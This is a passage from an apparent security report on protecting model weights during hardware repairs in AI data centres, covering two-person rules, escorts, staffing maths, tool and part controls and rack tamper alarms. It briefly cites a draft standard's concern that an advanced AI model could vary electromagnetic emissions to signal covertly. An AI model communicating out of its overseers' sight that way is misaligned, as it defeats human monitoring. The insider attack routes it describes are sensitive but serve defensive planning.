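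The first row is probably the most common kind of repair, since GPU, HBM and PCIe faults make up about four-fifths of the interruptions in Meta's table that can require hands-on work. In most repairs, then, the server on the bench holds no weights, and the second person should focus on what goes into it and on the machines beside it.

### Who makes the visits

An operator's own technicians probably do most routine repairs, and they have the most opportunity. They return to the same halls every day, know which racks belong to which job, and can often predict when a server will be open. They are also the easiest group for the operator to vet and train.

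Contractors may work on cooling, power and cabling as well as repairs, and may move between several customers' sites. Most have no reason to touch a server, so work that brings them to an open server should stand out.

A manufacturer's engineer usually comes to fix faults that local staff couldn't. The visit is often long, and the engineer brings special tools and a laptop and may know the equipment far better than the escort does. An escort who can't tell a normal diagnostic step from an unusual one provides little protection. The draft SL5 standard requires someone with the highest clearance to escort vendors continuously and the site to log everything the vendors do.

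Installers handle more servers than anyone else while a site is growing. At 137 new servers a day, they would open about twice as many as repair staff do in the central case. They usually arrive before the weights do, so they have no weights to steal, but a device they planted could stay in place for years. The draft standard calls for physically inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards.

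Disposal firms may never enter the hall, but they receive the drives and boards that technicians have removed, often in large batches and some time after anyone last checked them.

### Documented insider cases

The best-documented case of data-bearing equipment going missing involves a disposal firm. Staub (2025), in *ITAD employee admits to stealing and reselling devices*, reports that Nikhil Parekh, a driver who worked on disposal jobs for Wisetek, pleaded guilty over the theft of customers' equipment in 2023, including sensitive devices from US federal agencies. Parekh and others resold the equipment and supplied fake certificates. According to a later Resource Recycling report on the sentencing, the investigation focused on 500 devices, but Parekh admitted to stealing thousands and couldn't remember how many. Little or none of the data on the devices had been destroyed, and many are still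 unaccounted for.

An older case shows how easily someone can carry parts out of a building. ITPro's *EMC engineer steals $1 million of tech gear* reports that Kevin Kelly, a test engineer at the storage company EMC, took $930,000 of goods out of a North Carolina factory in a small bag and resold them. Kelly, like Parekh, seems to have wanted the hardware's resale value, not the data.

The sabotage cases involved software, and neither required physical access to a rack. After a reorganisation reduced his responsibilities, Davis Lu, a software developer from Houston, planted code that crashed his employer's systems and blocked logins, according to the US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Convicted of Sabotaging his Employer’s Computer Systems and Deleting Data*. In another Department of Justice case, Edward Soybel, a former support contractor at the industrial supplier W.W. Grainger, broke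 into its servers several months after losing his job there and damaged the system that ran its dispensing machines.

Thiergart mentions the case closest to AI development, in which an engineer left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design.

None of these cases involved model weights or took place at a rack in an AI data centre, but that is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Stolen hardware eventually leaves a gap in an inventory, but copying data leaves the original in place, and a company that discovered such a theft might not announce it. The public record gives operators one clear reason for concern about removed parts. Parekh's customers had paperwork for equipment that someone else was selling, and a site that retires 1,900 drives a year would have to trust similar paperwork unless it destroyed the drives itself.

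## Staffing the two-person rule and escorts

In most repairs, a technician works on an open server next to running machines. The usual safeguard is a second person who watches, and a site that repairs servers day and night needs many watchers. The number depends on details the rules partly leave open, such as who may watch and where they have to stand.

### What the rules require

Armed forces use the two-person rule to protect cryptographic keys, which, like model weights, a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. A U.S. Air Force instruction applies the rule to all Top Secret keys and to the equipment that generates them. According to *Two-Person Integrity*, a training text on handling such material, two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles it. The containers have two combination locks, and no one may hold both combinations, so nobody can open a container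 alone even when the material is unattended.

Other versions are looser. *Security Checks*, another training text, describes a rule for Top Secret areas that lets one person stay alone briefly during working hours and doesn't require both people to have equal access. An assessor told that a site has a two-person rule should ask what happens when one person leaves to fetch a part.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues sorts AI data centre staff into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to custodians of model weights (SenL-5). It requires two authorised people to be present at all times in protected areas called Red Zones. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, so SenL-4 staff need the same continuous escort as vendors. Any system with a network path to the weights must be inside a Red Zone, so a technician who only changes fans in a training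 hall is subject to the same rule as one who replaces GPUs.

RAND is stricter about outsiders than Thiergart and colleagues, who would let a manufacturer's engineer in under escort. From SL4 upwards, RAND never allows third parties access to the weights or the protected area around them, so the engineer could not come to the rack. An operator that follows RAND has to train its own staff to do the hardest repairs or send faulty equipment out of the building.

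Under RAND's SL4, even a pair needs further approval to enter, and this rule is much easier to staff. If a dispatcher spent five minutes checking each pair against a repair ticket, the reference cluster's 4.3 visits an hour would take about a third of one person's time.

These rules are new, and their supporters are still working out how to apply them. *Guy*, a profile of an SL5 team researcher from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes the team as building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres with leading AI developers. The staffing figures below are therefore calculated, not drawn from operating experience.

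### How many technicians the visits need

Little's law, a basic result about queues, gives the average number of visits in progress:

visits under way = visits per hour × hours per visit

In the central case, technicians make 4.3 visits an hour and each visit lasts 1.5 hours, so about 6.5 visits are under way at any moment. The 1.5 hours is an assumption that covers getting into the hall, walking to the rack, doing the repair, closing the server and writing up the work. An operator can replace this figure with the average from its own tickets.

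Technicians need time for breaks and handovers, and some slack for busy hours. If they spend 60% of their shift at a rack, the site needs 6.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 11, on duty at once. Each post must be covered 168 hours a week, and one person covers perhaps 34 after leave, sickness and training, so a post takes five people. That makes about 55 technicians, or 110 if everyone works in pairs. The high case needs about 270, or 530 in pairs.

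The next table shows how much depends on the length of a visit.

| Hours per visit | Central case: technicians | Central case: in pairs | High case: technicians | High case: in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 36 | 89 | 178 |
| 1 | 36 | 72 | 178 | 356 |
| 1.5 | 54 | 108 | 267 | 533 |
| 2 | 72 | 144 | 356 | 711 |
| 3 | 108 | 217 | 533 | 1,067 |

Security checks make visits longer, and under the two-person rule each extra minute takes up two people's time. If searching tools, matching parts to the ticket and passing through a double-doored entry added 20 minutes to each visit, the staff needed in the central case would rise from about 110 people to 132. A pair that repairs three servers on one trip goes through those checks once, so grouping jobs saves more time at a secure site than at an ordinary one.

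This is about one technician for every 900 servers, or one for every 450 if technicians work in pairs. An operator can compare this with its existing repair team, excluding electricians, guards and cooling staff. If its own ratio is very different, the visit count or visit length is probably wrong for that site.

An estimate that doubles the team may overstate the extra cost, because some repairs already take two people. An eight-GPU server weighs well over 100 kilograms, and one technician can't safely slide it out and lift it. But a colleague who helps with the lift and then leaves doesn't satisfy the rule.

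### When pairs are scarce

A site that can't find 110 suitable people will have fewer pairs on duty, and some servers will wait. The table below applies the Erlang C formula, a standard way to calculate queues with several workers, to the central case. It assumes that visits arrive at random and vary widely in length.

| Pairs on duty | People on the roster | Share of visits that wait | Average wait | Visits waiting at any moment |
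|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 110 | 8% | 2 minutes | 0.1 |
| 9 | 90 | 28% | 10 minutes | 0.7 |
| 8 | 80 | 49% | 29 minutes | 2 |
| 7 | 70 | 80% | 2.4 hours | 10 |
| 6 | 60 | All | Grows without limit | 8 more every day |

On these numbers, 11 pairs looks like more than the cluster needs. Even with seven, only about ten of 50,000 servers would be waiting for a pair at any moment, and spare servers would easily cover them. Even if each wait took a whole 72-GPU rack out of use, the ten racks would be less than 0.2% of the cluster.

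Running with seven pairs is also risky because they can finish at most 112 visits a day, and the central case expects 104. If one person calls in sick and nobody can cover, only six pairs remain, and the queue grows until someone adds staff or breaks the two-person rule. Even at full strength, each pair would spend about 11 hours of a 12-hour shift (93%) at the racks, and nobody can stay attentive at that pace for long.

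New servers could require more visits than a full team can make. The earlier estimate was 183 visits a day when a tenth of the cluster is in its first months, but 11 pairs working without a break could manage only 176. A planner should size the team for this opening period, or arrange for installers to repair new servers before the halls that house them hold any model weights. For a settled cluster, nine pairs is a reasonable minimum.

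### Two people in the hall or two at the rack

Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people in the Red Zone, but they don't specify whether both have to be at the same rack. RAND's SL5 wording is closer to a per-rack rule, since nobody may interact with the system without another trusted person. If both people only have to be in the same hall, a site could comply with two technicians working at opposite ends of the room, where neither would see what the other was doing.

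The hall-wide version isn't much cheaper for the reference cluster, because visits rarely overlap in the same building. The 6.5 visits under way at any time are spread over 17 buildings, an average of 0.38 per building. If visits are random, a building has none 68% of the time, exactly one 26% of the time, and two or more 6% of the time. So when someone is at work in a building, theirs is the only visit there about four times in five, and a second technician would still have to come in. The hall-wide version would save much money only in very large halls, where the second technician is least likely to see what the first is doing.

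If "at all times" means two people must stay in each building even when nothing is broken, the site needs 17 × 2 × 5, or 170 people. Most operators would probably read the rule as applying whenever anyone is inside, but a planner should settle this with the assessor early.

Stationing a repair pair in each building also takes 170 people and gives slower service than a shared team of 110. Each pair would be busy only 38% of the time, but visits would wait nearly an hour on average because a pair in one building couldn't help with a second fault in another. The advantage is that each technician needs access to only one building, whereas members of a shared team need access to all 17, so a single dishonest member could reach every copy of the model.

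### Escorting technicians without clearance

So far every technician has passed full vetting. Many sites use contractors who haven't, and then the second person is an escort.

*Maintenance Personnel*, from FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal use, reproduces a control from the government's main catalogue of security measures, published by the standards agency NIST. The control requires operators to keep a list of authorised maintenance staff and to check the authorisation of anyone who works without an escort. When a technician lacks clearance, the escort must be fully cleared, authorised and technically qualified, and the operator must wipe all memory in the system and remove or disconnect all its storage before the work starts. At its Class C requirement level, FedRAMP makes only the escort compulsory, so a provider could comply with the drives still in the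 machine.

Switching off the server under repair wipes its memory, but a cleared person also has to remove the drives, which makes the visit longer. The neighbouring servers are harder to secure because they are still training. Where an operator can't wipe or disconnect equipment, NIST lets the operator define other controls. These could include a lockable cover on the neighbouring server, and at most sites they will include the escort.

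GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, has similar rules. It prefers cleared technicians who work on site (*Product Maintenance and Repairs*, 2025). An uncleared technician must have an escort who has the right clearance, has been briefed and has the authority to direct the work. The escort should also know the product well enough to understand the repair, and there should be enough escorts to oversee all activity. GCSB uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so it recommends the technical knowledge that the NIST control requires.

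The next table applies these options to the central case.

| Arrangement | Cleared staff | Technicians without clearance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cleared technicians | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| One technician, one cleared escort | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| One technician, two cleared people | 110 | 55 | 165 |
| Two technicians, one cleared escort | 28 | 55 | 83 |

The one-to-one arrangement is attractive mainly because it halves the number of people who need clearance, but it may not satisfy the draft SL5 standard. If two authorised people must be present at all times, and a contractor doesn't count as authorised, each visit needs two cleared staff as well as the contractor. The site would then vet as many people as if it had used its own technicians, and would also pay for 55 contractors.

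One escort can cover two technicians only if they are working at neighbouring racks at the same time, and the reference cluster rarely has two visits in one building at once. Even then, the escort can watch only one technician's hands at a time. GCSB doesn't specify a ratio, but a planner could reasonably assign one escort per technician for work on any open server near running machines.

Higher ratios of technicians to escorts make more sense for installation. At 137 new servers a day and an assumed two hours each, about 11 installations would be under way at once. With one escort for every four installers, a hall without model weights would need only three escorts at a time. The servers would still have to be inspected before first use to find any device an installer had hidden.

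### Why the escort has to understand the repair

A manufacturer's engineer who comes to fix a server that keeps losing two GPUs might open the chassis, connect a laptop to the management port, update some firmware and swap a PCIe riser card. A security guard acting as escort would notice if the engineer opened the wrong rack, took a photograph or pocketed a drive. But the guard wouldn't know whether the repair required the firmware update, whether the laptop was on the right port, or whether the new card had an extra chip on it.

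An untrained escort therefore gives some protection against theft and very little against a planted device, though the log would still record the visit as fully escorted. NIST explains, in text reproduced on the Open Security Architecture site, that a supervisor's technical competence has to relate to the maintenance being done. General IT knowledge may not be enough to supervise an engineer working on a liquid-cooled GPU board.

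Preparation can close part of the gap. The work order can list the expected part numbers and the ports the engineer may use, and the escort can photograph the open server before and after the repair. A guard can then spot a card that isn't on the list. The list doesn't help when the engineer finds something unexpected and changes the plan. This happens often when local staff have already failed to fix the fault.

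At that point, the escort has to decide whether to stop the work. This decision requires the authority over the technician that GCSB says an escort must have, but that authority is of little use if the escort doesn't know what normal work looks like. It is probably easier to vet experienced technicians than to teach guards to diagnose servers, and a second technician can also take over when the first gets tired. Guards are still useful at the door, where they check people and bags.

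The same NIST text covers vendors who arrive with little or no notice, and allows temporary credentials that work once or for a very short time. Operators shouldn't use these credentials in place of an escort, because they don't control what a vendor does once inside.

### How pairs fail in routine work

The reference cluster would have about 38,000 visits a year in the central case, so each of 110 technicians would watch about 345 of them and might never see an attack. Watching repairs is dull, and many will start to chat or read the next ticket. Their records usually show this, because a watcher who fills in the whole log at the end of the visit, or can't name the part that was installed, wasn't following. It helps to give the watcher a task, such as reading out the serial number of each new part and initialling each step as it happens.

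Tests also help. At SL4, RAND recommends that outside testers try to defeat a site's physical security. If testers tried to slip in an unlisted part during one in every hundred visits, each watcher would face three or four attempts a year, and the operator would learn how many got through.

A watcher can also become absorbed in the repair. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, describes "task fixation", where people concentrate so hard on one task that they stop noticing others and may ignore alarms. With a stubborn fault, both technicians can end up working on the same connector while nobody watches the next server or the tool bag. A supervisor can spot this when the watcher starts handling parts. The institute describes a "2-challenge rule" from crew resource management, a kind of teamwork training. Anyone who notices a problem raises it twice, then takes it to management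 if nothing changes. A junior watcher can use the rule to stop a senior colleague without having to persuade them.

Fatigue makes both problems worse, particularly at night. An operator can check for fatigue by sorting its tickets by hour of the shift. If technicians redo more repairs or leave more gaps in the log during the last few hours, the shifts are too long. The usual remedies are shorter shifts, regular breaks and swapping the roles of watcher and repairer between visits. All of them need spare people, which is the best reason to plan for technicians to spend 60% of a shift at the racks instead of 80%.

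Collusion is harder to detect, because two people who cooperate can keep a perfect log. NIST suggests rotating the people who authorise sensitive actions together, and Thiergart and colleagues include that advice in their draft. Suppose two of the 110 technicians are colluding. If they are permanent partners, they make about 690 visits a year with nobody honest present. If a dispatcher picks partners at random from the whole team, there are 5,995 possible pairs, so the two would be paired on about six visits a year.

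Six visits could still be enough to plant a device, so random pairing doesn't fully solve the problem. It works better if the dispatcher also chooses the server, so that the pair can't pick their target. Random pairing is less effective in small teams. If each building had its own ten technicians, two colluders in the same building would share about 50 visits a year. Limiting people to one building reduces how much they can reach but gives dishonest pairs more opportunities, so an operator has to decide which risk matters more. Possible signs of collusion include people who keep swapping shifts to work together and repeat visits to racks where nobody later finds a fault.

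Permanent pairing is a problem even when both partners are honest. Friends excuse small lapses, and after a year neither may be willing to report the other for bringing in a phone. A long record with no challenges is suspicious in a pair that works together every day. But people who know each other well are more likely to notice when something has changed. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking information, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. One compromise is to keep a stable shift team and change the partners within it every day.

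Finally, managers want broken machines repaired quickly. If a large run is waiting for servers, a shift leader can double the repair rate by splitting each pair, and nobody will notice unless they check the logs. Signs of this include one person signing as watcher at two racks at once, or a rise in emergency exceptions just before a deadline. RAND puts security ahead of uptime only at SL5, but from SL4 it wants the security team to have enough power to refuse requests from developers and managers. An operator can reduce the pressure by keeping more spare servers and by judging shift leaders on complete records as well as finished repairs.

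### Wages or vetted people?

Paying two people to do one person's job would be affordable at this scale. If each technician costs $150,000 a year, including overheads, the 55 extra people in the central case would cost about $8 million a year, and the 265 or so in the high case about $40 million. The cluster's 400,000 GPUs cost $2.4 billion a year, assuming a price of $30,000 each spread over five years. Pairing would add about 0.3% to that hardware cost in the central case and 1.7% in the high case. Even if wages were twice as high, the extra cost would be small next to the hardware.

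The supply of vetted people is a more serious limit. Under the draft SL5 standard, every technician who enters without an escort needs the same level of vetting as the people who look after the weights. Candidates fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the operator interviews them and their references. They then accept intensive monitoring and restrictions that continue after they leave the job. The operator repeats the screening every 13 months, which means about two screenings a week for 110 people and about nine for 530. RAND's SL3 includes extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to sensitive systems, which would more than double that work if it covered technicians.

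Hiring quickly would be difficult. The SL5 task force wants AI developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A site that started with no vetted technicians would have to vet more than four people a week to reach 110 in that time, and about 20 a week to reach 530. Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access during vetting if the operator adds other safeguards, but the obvious safeguard is an escort, who also has to be SenL-5.

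Governments accept a similar delay for cryptographic material. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a US contractor can't receive it until the contractor's security officer and the managers of its account have final clearances. The equivalent for an AI site would be to build up the vetted team while the halls are still empty.

Thiergart and colleagues call even complete private vetting inherently limited and suggest that companies may need government help, such as classified contracts or new legal powers. They also list unsolved problems with screening people who aren't US citizens and with monitoring staff in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. Government help could let operators recruit people who already hold clearances, though they would be competing with agencies and defence contractors for the same people.

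It is also unclear how many trusted people is too many. RAND's SL3 allows at most 50 people direct access to the weights on an isolated network, and at most 20 people the ability to copy them. Some of RAND's experts insisted on a total in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. These limits cover access through software, so a technician without a login doesn't count towards them. But a team of 110 technicians would be larger than either group, and about the size of the security team that RAND recommends at SL4.

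The two-person rule also becomes less effective as the team grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each vetted person has a one in 1,000 chance of working for an attacker in a given year, independently of the others. A central-case site with 55 technicians working alone would have about a 5% chance of employing at least one such person. With 110 technicians in pairs, an attacker would need at least two, which has about a 0.6% chance. In the high case, the chance falls only from 23% with 267 people working alone to 10% with 533 in pairs.

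So the rule cuts the risk about tenfold at the central visit rate but only by about half at the high rate. Random pairing lowers the risk further, since two dishonest technicians still have to end up at the same server. An attacker who recruits two friends raises the risk, because the two are no longer independent.

Keeping rack access separate from administrator rights would limit the damage a dishonest technician could do. But the draft standard doesn't define a level for people who need access to the racks but not the data, and a SenL-4 technician would still need an escort. Adding such a level would leave fewer people with full custodian status, but it would also put less thoroughly vetted staff beside running servers.

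## Controlling tools, devices and parts at the rack

A second technician or an escort can only react to what they notice. Device controls limit what anyone can bring to a rack, connect to it or carry away, and they leave records that someone outside the hall can check. Following one repair from start to finish is a good way to find gaps in these controls. Suppose the memory on one GPU is failing, the server is already out of the training job, and two technicians are about to replace the GPU.

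### The work ticket

A work ticket links a technician's visit to a known fault. In Google's repair process, software chooses the part and the action before the technician leaves for the rack. A ticket can therefore name the server, the rack, the part, the two technicians and a time window. Every later check can then compare what happened with what the ticket allowed.

FedRAMP's *Maintenance (MA)* reproduces NIST's maintenance controls, which require operators to approve and monitor all maintenance and review the records. Only Class D, the strictest level listed, requires operators to produce those records automatically. At 104 visits a day, handwritten records would be nearly useless for spotting a problem in time.

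A ticket is weak evidence that a server needs repair if technicians can write their own. It's safer for software to open the ticket when a server fails its tests, and for a dispatcher to assign the technicians. An assessor should look for tickets on servers that passed their tests, tickets created minutes before the rack was opened, and tickets edited afterwards.

Technicians also make honest mistakes in tickets. Wen and colleagues note that when technicians reseat several parts at once, it is hard to tell afterwards which one was faulty.

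### Tools and laptops

At the entrance to the hall, someone checks what the pair is carrying because, according to NIST text reproduced on STIGViewer, maintenance tools can bring malicious code into a facility with or without the technician's knowledge.

At Classes C and D, FedRAMP requires operators to approve tools, inspect them for unauthorised changes and scan diagnostic media before use. A tool can't leave with the operator's data on it unless a designated official grants an exemption. NIST has a control for monitoring tools that run with high privileges, but no FedRAMP level requires it. A site that holds model weights should probably adopt it anyway, because a debugging tool that can read a server's memory runs with high privileges.

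These rules don't cover functions built into the system, because NIST doesn't count them as maintenance tools. CSF Tools' *MA-3* gives the monitoring port of an Ethernet switch as an example. On a training network, that port can copy other machines' traffic to a laptop. A check at the door won't catch this, so an operator has to disable the port in the switch's settings and log any change.

If each pair brought in a laptop, the site would check about 38,000 laptops a year, both on the way in and on the way out. Keeping laptops permanently in the halls is much easier. The reference cluster averages 0.38 visits under way per building, so three laptops in each of its 17 buildings would nearly always be enough. Inspecting all 51 every week takes about 2,700 checks a year. But each laptop might connect to more than 700 servers a year, so a single infected one could do a lot of harm. Reinstalling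 its software from an approved copy before each visit would reduce that risk.

Thiergart and colleagues go further and ban all wireless devices from Red Zones, where equipment must have its wireless functions removed or disabled. That rules out many ordinary barcode scanners and thermal cameras. They also ban cameras. This ban appears in a control for video-conferencing equipment, and it isn't clear whether it covers security cameras or a camera used to photograph a server before and after a repair. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, by contrast, recommends video surveillance of computing facilities. An operator should ask its assessor which cameras are allowed before designing the repair procedure.

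A failure at this step usually shows up as a mismatch, such as a tool missing from its tray at the end of the visit, a laptop whose software differs from the approved copy, or a USB device that appears in a server's logs but is not listed on any ticket.

### Opening the rack

The most detailed public account of controls at the rack is a Google document last updated in May 2024. It covers what Google calls the "physical-to-logical space", from arm's length of a machine to the software running on it. Google assumes that some attackers have legitimate access to the data centre floor, and controls on repair staff should assume the same. The scheme has three parts.

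Hardening the hardware gives a visitor fewer ways to compromise a machine. Google removes or disables exposed ports and locks down the rest in firmware, so plugging a USB stick into a front panel does nothing. It encrypts stored data and monitors drives for tampering. Where the hardware supports it, Google also uses attestation to keep unauthorised devices from joining the running system. It sometimes adds lockable rack enclosures, which keep passers-by away from the machines and can set off an alarm.

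The next part, which Google calls anomalous event detection, uses software on the management controller or in the operating system to report logins, newly inserted devices and alarms from sensors, such as an enclosure's tamper sensor. An attacker who controlled the management controller could presumably silence these reports. Some machines therefore have a hardware root of trust, a protected component that lets the controller prove it started with approved firmware.

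The last part is an automatic response, which Google calls system self-defence. Google combines the signals into a small set of high-risk events, such as a rack door alarm together with a signal that someone has opened a machine's chassis. Software on the affected machines can then shut down sensitive services and wipe their data, the network can cut off the rack, and the work can move to other machines or data centres.

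Google concludes that an attacker who reaches a machine can't extract any data or move on to other machines, but it publishes no test results or false-alarm rates to support this. The scheme also suits cloud computing better than training, because a customer's virtual machine can restart elsewhere without disturbing anyone, while a server that drops out of a training job stops thousands of others.

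The alarms also depend on the management controllers, which an attacker may want to control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends giving the management network the highest level of protection. Connecting the door sensors to the building's alarm system also makes sense, because an attacker who takes over one server's controller then can't silence both signals.

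FedRAMP certification doesn't show that a site has anything like Google's scheme. FedRAMP's *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)* includes NIST's controls for lockable casings, tamper protection and automatic responses to intrusion, but all three are optional at every FedRAMP level.

### Shielded enclosures

The rack enclosures in the draft SL5 standard are also meant to block the electromagnetic signals that electronic equipment gives off, from which a skilled attacker can sometimes recover information. Thiergart and colleagues also raise the possibility that an advanced AI model could deliberately vary these signals to communicate in secret. They require shielded racks for any system in a Weight Enclave that processes a protected model.

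The racks must meet a US National Security Agency specification of 100 decibels of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, though the draft leaves open whether a weaker specification would be enough. Attenuation of 100 decibels reduces a signal's power by a factor of ten billion.

A rack's shielding only works while its door is shut. In the central case, about 6.5 visits are under way at any moment, so several racks would usually be open somewhere on the site. Thiergart and colleagues also require shielding around the whole Red Zone, which still blocks signals from leaving the building. But a receiver inside the hall could pick up signals from an open rack, and the technician is the person best placed to have one. The door seals wear with use, and technicians would open the door of a 72-GPU rack every 54 days on average. Warning signs include doors that stay open long after a repair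 and frequent alarms from doors that haven't closed properly.

### When every repair sets off an alarm

Google gives an open rack door and an open chassis as an example of a high-risk event, but this also happens during ordinary repairs. If every visit in the central case produced both signals, the reference cluster would have about 38,000 of these events a year. The true number would be a little lower, because a technician can clean a fibre without opening a server. Repairs to GPUs, memory and PCIe devices need an open chassis, and these would still produce about 31,000 events a year.

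Requiring both a door alarm and a chassis alarm is still useful because it filters out false alarms from faulty sensors. If each door and chassis sensor gives one false alarm every ten years, a site with 25,000 two-server racks would get about 7,500 a year. If the faults are independent, the site would get a false door alarm and a false chassis alarm from the same rack within ten minutes of each other only about once in 50 years. Repairs set off both sensors every time, so the ticket is the only way to distinguish a repair from a break-in.

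When the signals arrive, software can check whether the rack has an open ticket, whether the open chassis belongs to the server on that ticket, and whether the time is within the ticket's window. The badge records at the door should also show the two people assigned. If everything matches, the software only logs the event.

Checking the server's identity protects the neighbouring machines, because the alarm goes off if technicians open the wrong server, even when they are authorised to be at the rack. The time window makes it hard for an intruder to succeed by luck. With 104 windows a day of 1.5 hours each, an opening at a random rack and time has about a one in 4,000 chance of falling inside one. If each window lasted a whole 12-hour shift, the chance would be about one in 480.

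The next table shows how many events would still need a response, depending on how often an honest visit fails to match its ticket. The percentages are illustrative, since operators don't seem to publish real figures.

| Share of visits that don't match | Central case, per year | High case, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no matching) | 38,000 | 187,000 |
| 10% | 3,800 | 18,700 |
| 2% | 760 | 3,700 |
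| 0.5% | 190 | 930 |

Mismatches will come from repairs that overrun, misread labels and tickets that list the wrong server. At a 2% mismatch rate, the central case has about two a day, which a security team can investigate properly. At 10% it has ten a day, and staff will probably start closing them without investigating.

Accurate matching also matters because wrong responses interrupt training. Suppose one job uses the whole reference cluster and cutting off a rack stops it for 10 minutes. Responding to all 104 visits a day would stop training for more than 17 hours a day. Two false responses a day would stop it for only 20 minutes, or about 1.4% of the time. On the earlier assumption of $2.4 billion a year for GPUs, that lost time would still cost about $35 million a year, roughly four times the wages of the extra technicians required by the two-person rule.

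The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. A manager under pressure might switch off the automatic response or set it to send an email instead. An assessor should ask for the history of changes to those settings, particularly changes made during large runs.

A graded response would disrupt the job much less. If the ticketed server is opened outside its window, the network can cut it off at once without affecting the job, which it has already left. Unexpectedly opening a running server is more serious, and that server should wipe its memory immediately. This would add one interruption to the 115 the job already has each day. Waiting for a guard would be too slow, because the TEE.fail attack reportedly takes about three minutes, while Thiergart and colleagues allow five minutes to respond to an alarm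 where protected material isn't locked in approved containers.

Ticket matching raises no alarm when a technician misuses a valid visit, for example by adding a device to the open server. Many things a technician can touch, such as the outside ports and cables of the next server, may have no chassis sensor. An accomplice with software access could also generate a genuine ticket by making a chosen server fail its tests. Repeated repairs that find no fault are a warning sign of this, although faulty diagnosis produces the same pattern.

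### Emptying the rack first

An operator could avoid some of these problems by moving all work off a rack before anyone opens it, which engineers call draining. The whole rack would then be out of use for the length of the visit. For 72-GPU racks, the central case gives:

104 visits × 72 GPUs × 1.5 hours = 11,232 GPU-hours a day

Draining would idle about 0.12% of the reference cluster's 9.6 million daily GPU-hours, a loss of a little under $3 million a year. The high estimate is about 0.6%. With two eight-GPU servers per rack, the central estimate falls to 0.03%.

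When a job trains in lock-step, interrupting it can lose far more GPU time than those idle hours. Draining a 72-GPU rack for one visit idles 108 GPU-hours. Taking the rack out of a running job on 100,000 GPUs and restarting could stop all of them for up to 10 minutes, which is 16,700 GPU-hours, or about 150 times as much. Even the three-minute stall that Meta reports for its newer method would lose 5,000 GPU-hours. Planned stops for 104 visits would also add to the 115 unplanned ones, nearly doubling the number of interruptions.

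The operator can avoid most of the extra stops by waiting for the next failure and having software swap out the rack during the recovery. A job on the whole reference cluster would be interrupted about every 12.5 minutes. On 100,000 GPUs the average wait would be about 50 minutes, which hardly matters for a repair that has already waited hours. This works less well with Meta's newer method, because a rack would wait roughly 8 to 17 hours for a failure in its own replica.

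Operators could also take the whole rack out of service when its first server fails and leave it out until the repair is finished. If each of the 69 daily repairs took a day, this would idle about 1.2% of the fleet. Some operators of 72-GPU racks may already do this for speed.

Draining a training rack may not be worth the trouble, since even a 72-GPU rack holds only about 1% of a large model. The case for draining is much stronger for racks that answer users' requests, because one with 72 B200-class GPUs has enough memory for three complete copies of a 4-terabyte model, and the operator can send requests elsewhere without stopping anything. In either case, draining does not protect against a planted device.

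### The replacement part

The new GPU that technicians install could itself be a means of attack. In the central case, 69 repairs a day with one new part each would bring in about 25,000 parts a year. At every level it lists for this control, FedRAMP requires operators to authorise and record the parts that enter and leave.

Thiergart and colleagues recommend that operators test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests would check that each chip blocks the host server from its protected memory, proves its identity correctly and rejects unsigned firmware. For critical hardware, they also recommend X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

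Inspecting a random sample of parts is likely to catch a delivery with many altered parts, but will usually miss a single one. If 50 parts in a delivery of 500 have been altered, inspecting 50 at random will find at least one more than 99% of the time. If only one has been altered, the chance of finding it is 10%. An attacker who wants to reach a particular site needs only one altered part, so a high-security operator may have to inspect every part. At an assumed half hour per part, inspecting 69 parts a day would keep two stations busy for about 17 hours each.

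Operators can use attestation to check every GPU with little effort, if they compare each new chip's identity with the delivery record. But attestation only shows that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware. It doesn't reveal an extra component on the board, and most cables, fans and power supplies don't support it.

Fast delivery leaves little time to inspect replacement parts. NVIDIA's *Value Add Support Services* offers replacement hardware within four hours and, for its DGX systems, spares that customers buy in advance and manage themselves. A stock of spares gives the operator time to inspect each part. If the dispatcher picks a spare at random for each repair, someone who altered one can't know which server it will go into.

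The operator may have little choice of supplier, so its controls have to work on whatever parts the supplier sends. In the manual for its older DGX-2 system, for example, NVIDIA tells customers to use only the replacement parts it supplies.

Spares also need protection in storage. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces a control that requires operators to track any change to parts awaiting repair and to repaired parts awaiting return to service. Operators can easily overlook stored parts because the storeroom may be outside the area where the two-person rule applies. Technicians should stop the repair if a seal is broken or a serial number doesn't match the delivery record.

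### Closing and testing

Before closing the server, the pair counts the tools and compares the inside with a reference photograph. The sensors should then show that both the chassis and the door are shut. If a chassis is opened twice on the same ticket, someone should find out why.

If a ticket shows that technicians replaced a GPU but the chassis sensor reported no opening, the sensor is broken or someone has bypassed it. Repairs therefore test the alarm system about 104 times a day without extra work. The operator's software should list expected alarms that never came as well as unexpected ones, or the operator will miss these failures.

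The server then goes back through hours of tests. These show whether it works, but they would not detect a planted device that leaves it working normally. FedRAMP separately requires checking that all security controls the repair might have affected still work. For a GPU server, this check should cover firmware versions, disabled ports and attestation.

Comparing the server's parts list before and after the visit is probably the most useful extra check. If the ticket covers one GPU and two serial numbers have changed, the server shouldn't rejoin the job until someone explains the difference. The comparison won't detect a reseat, because the same part goes back in, and it can miss swaps of parts that don't report a serial number.

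Operators should keep records long enough to investigate a device found long after it was installed. RAND recommends keeping video and access logs for 90 days, but in the central case technicians visit an average server only about once every 480 days. If a technician finds a strange device during a repair, the footage of the previous repair will usually be gone. Operators could keep the photographs and parts lists for the life of the server, since these would take little storage.

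### Wiping or destroying the old part

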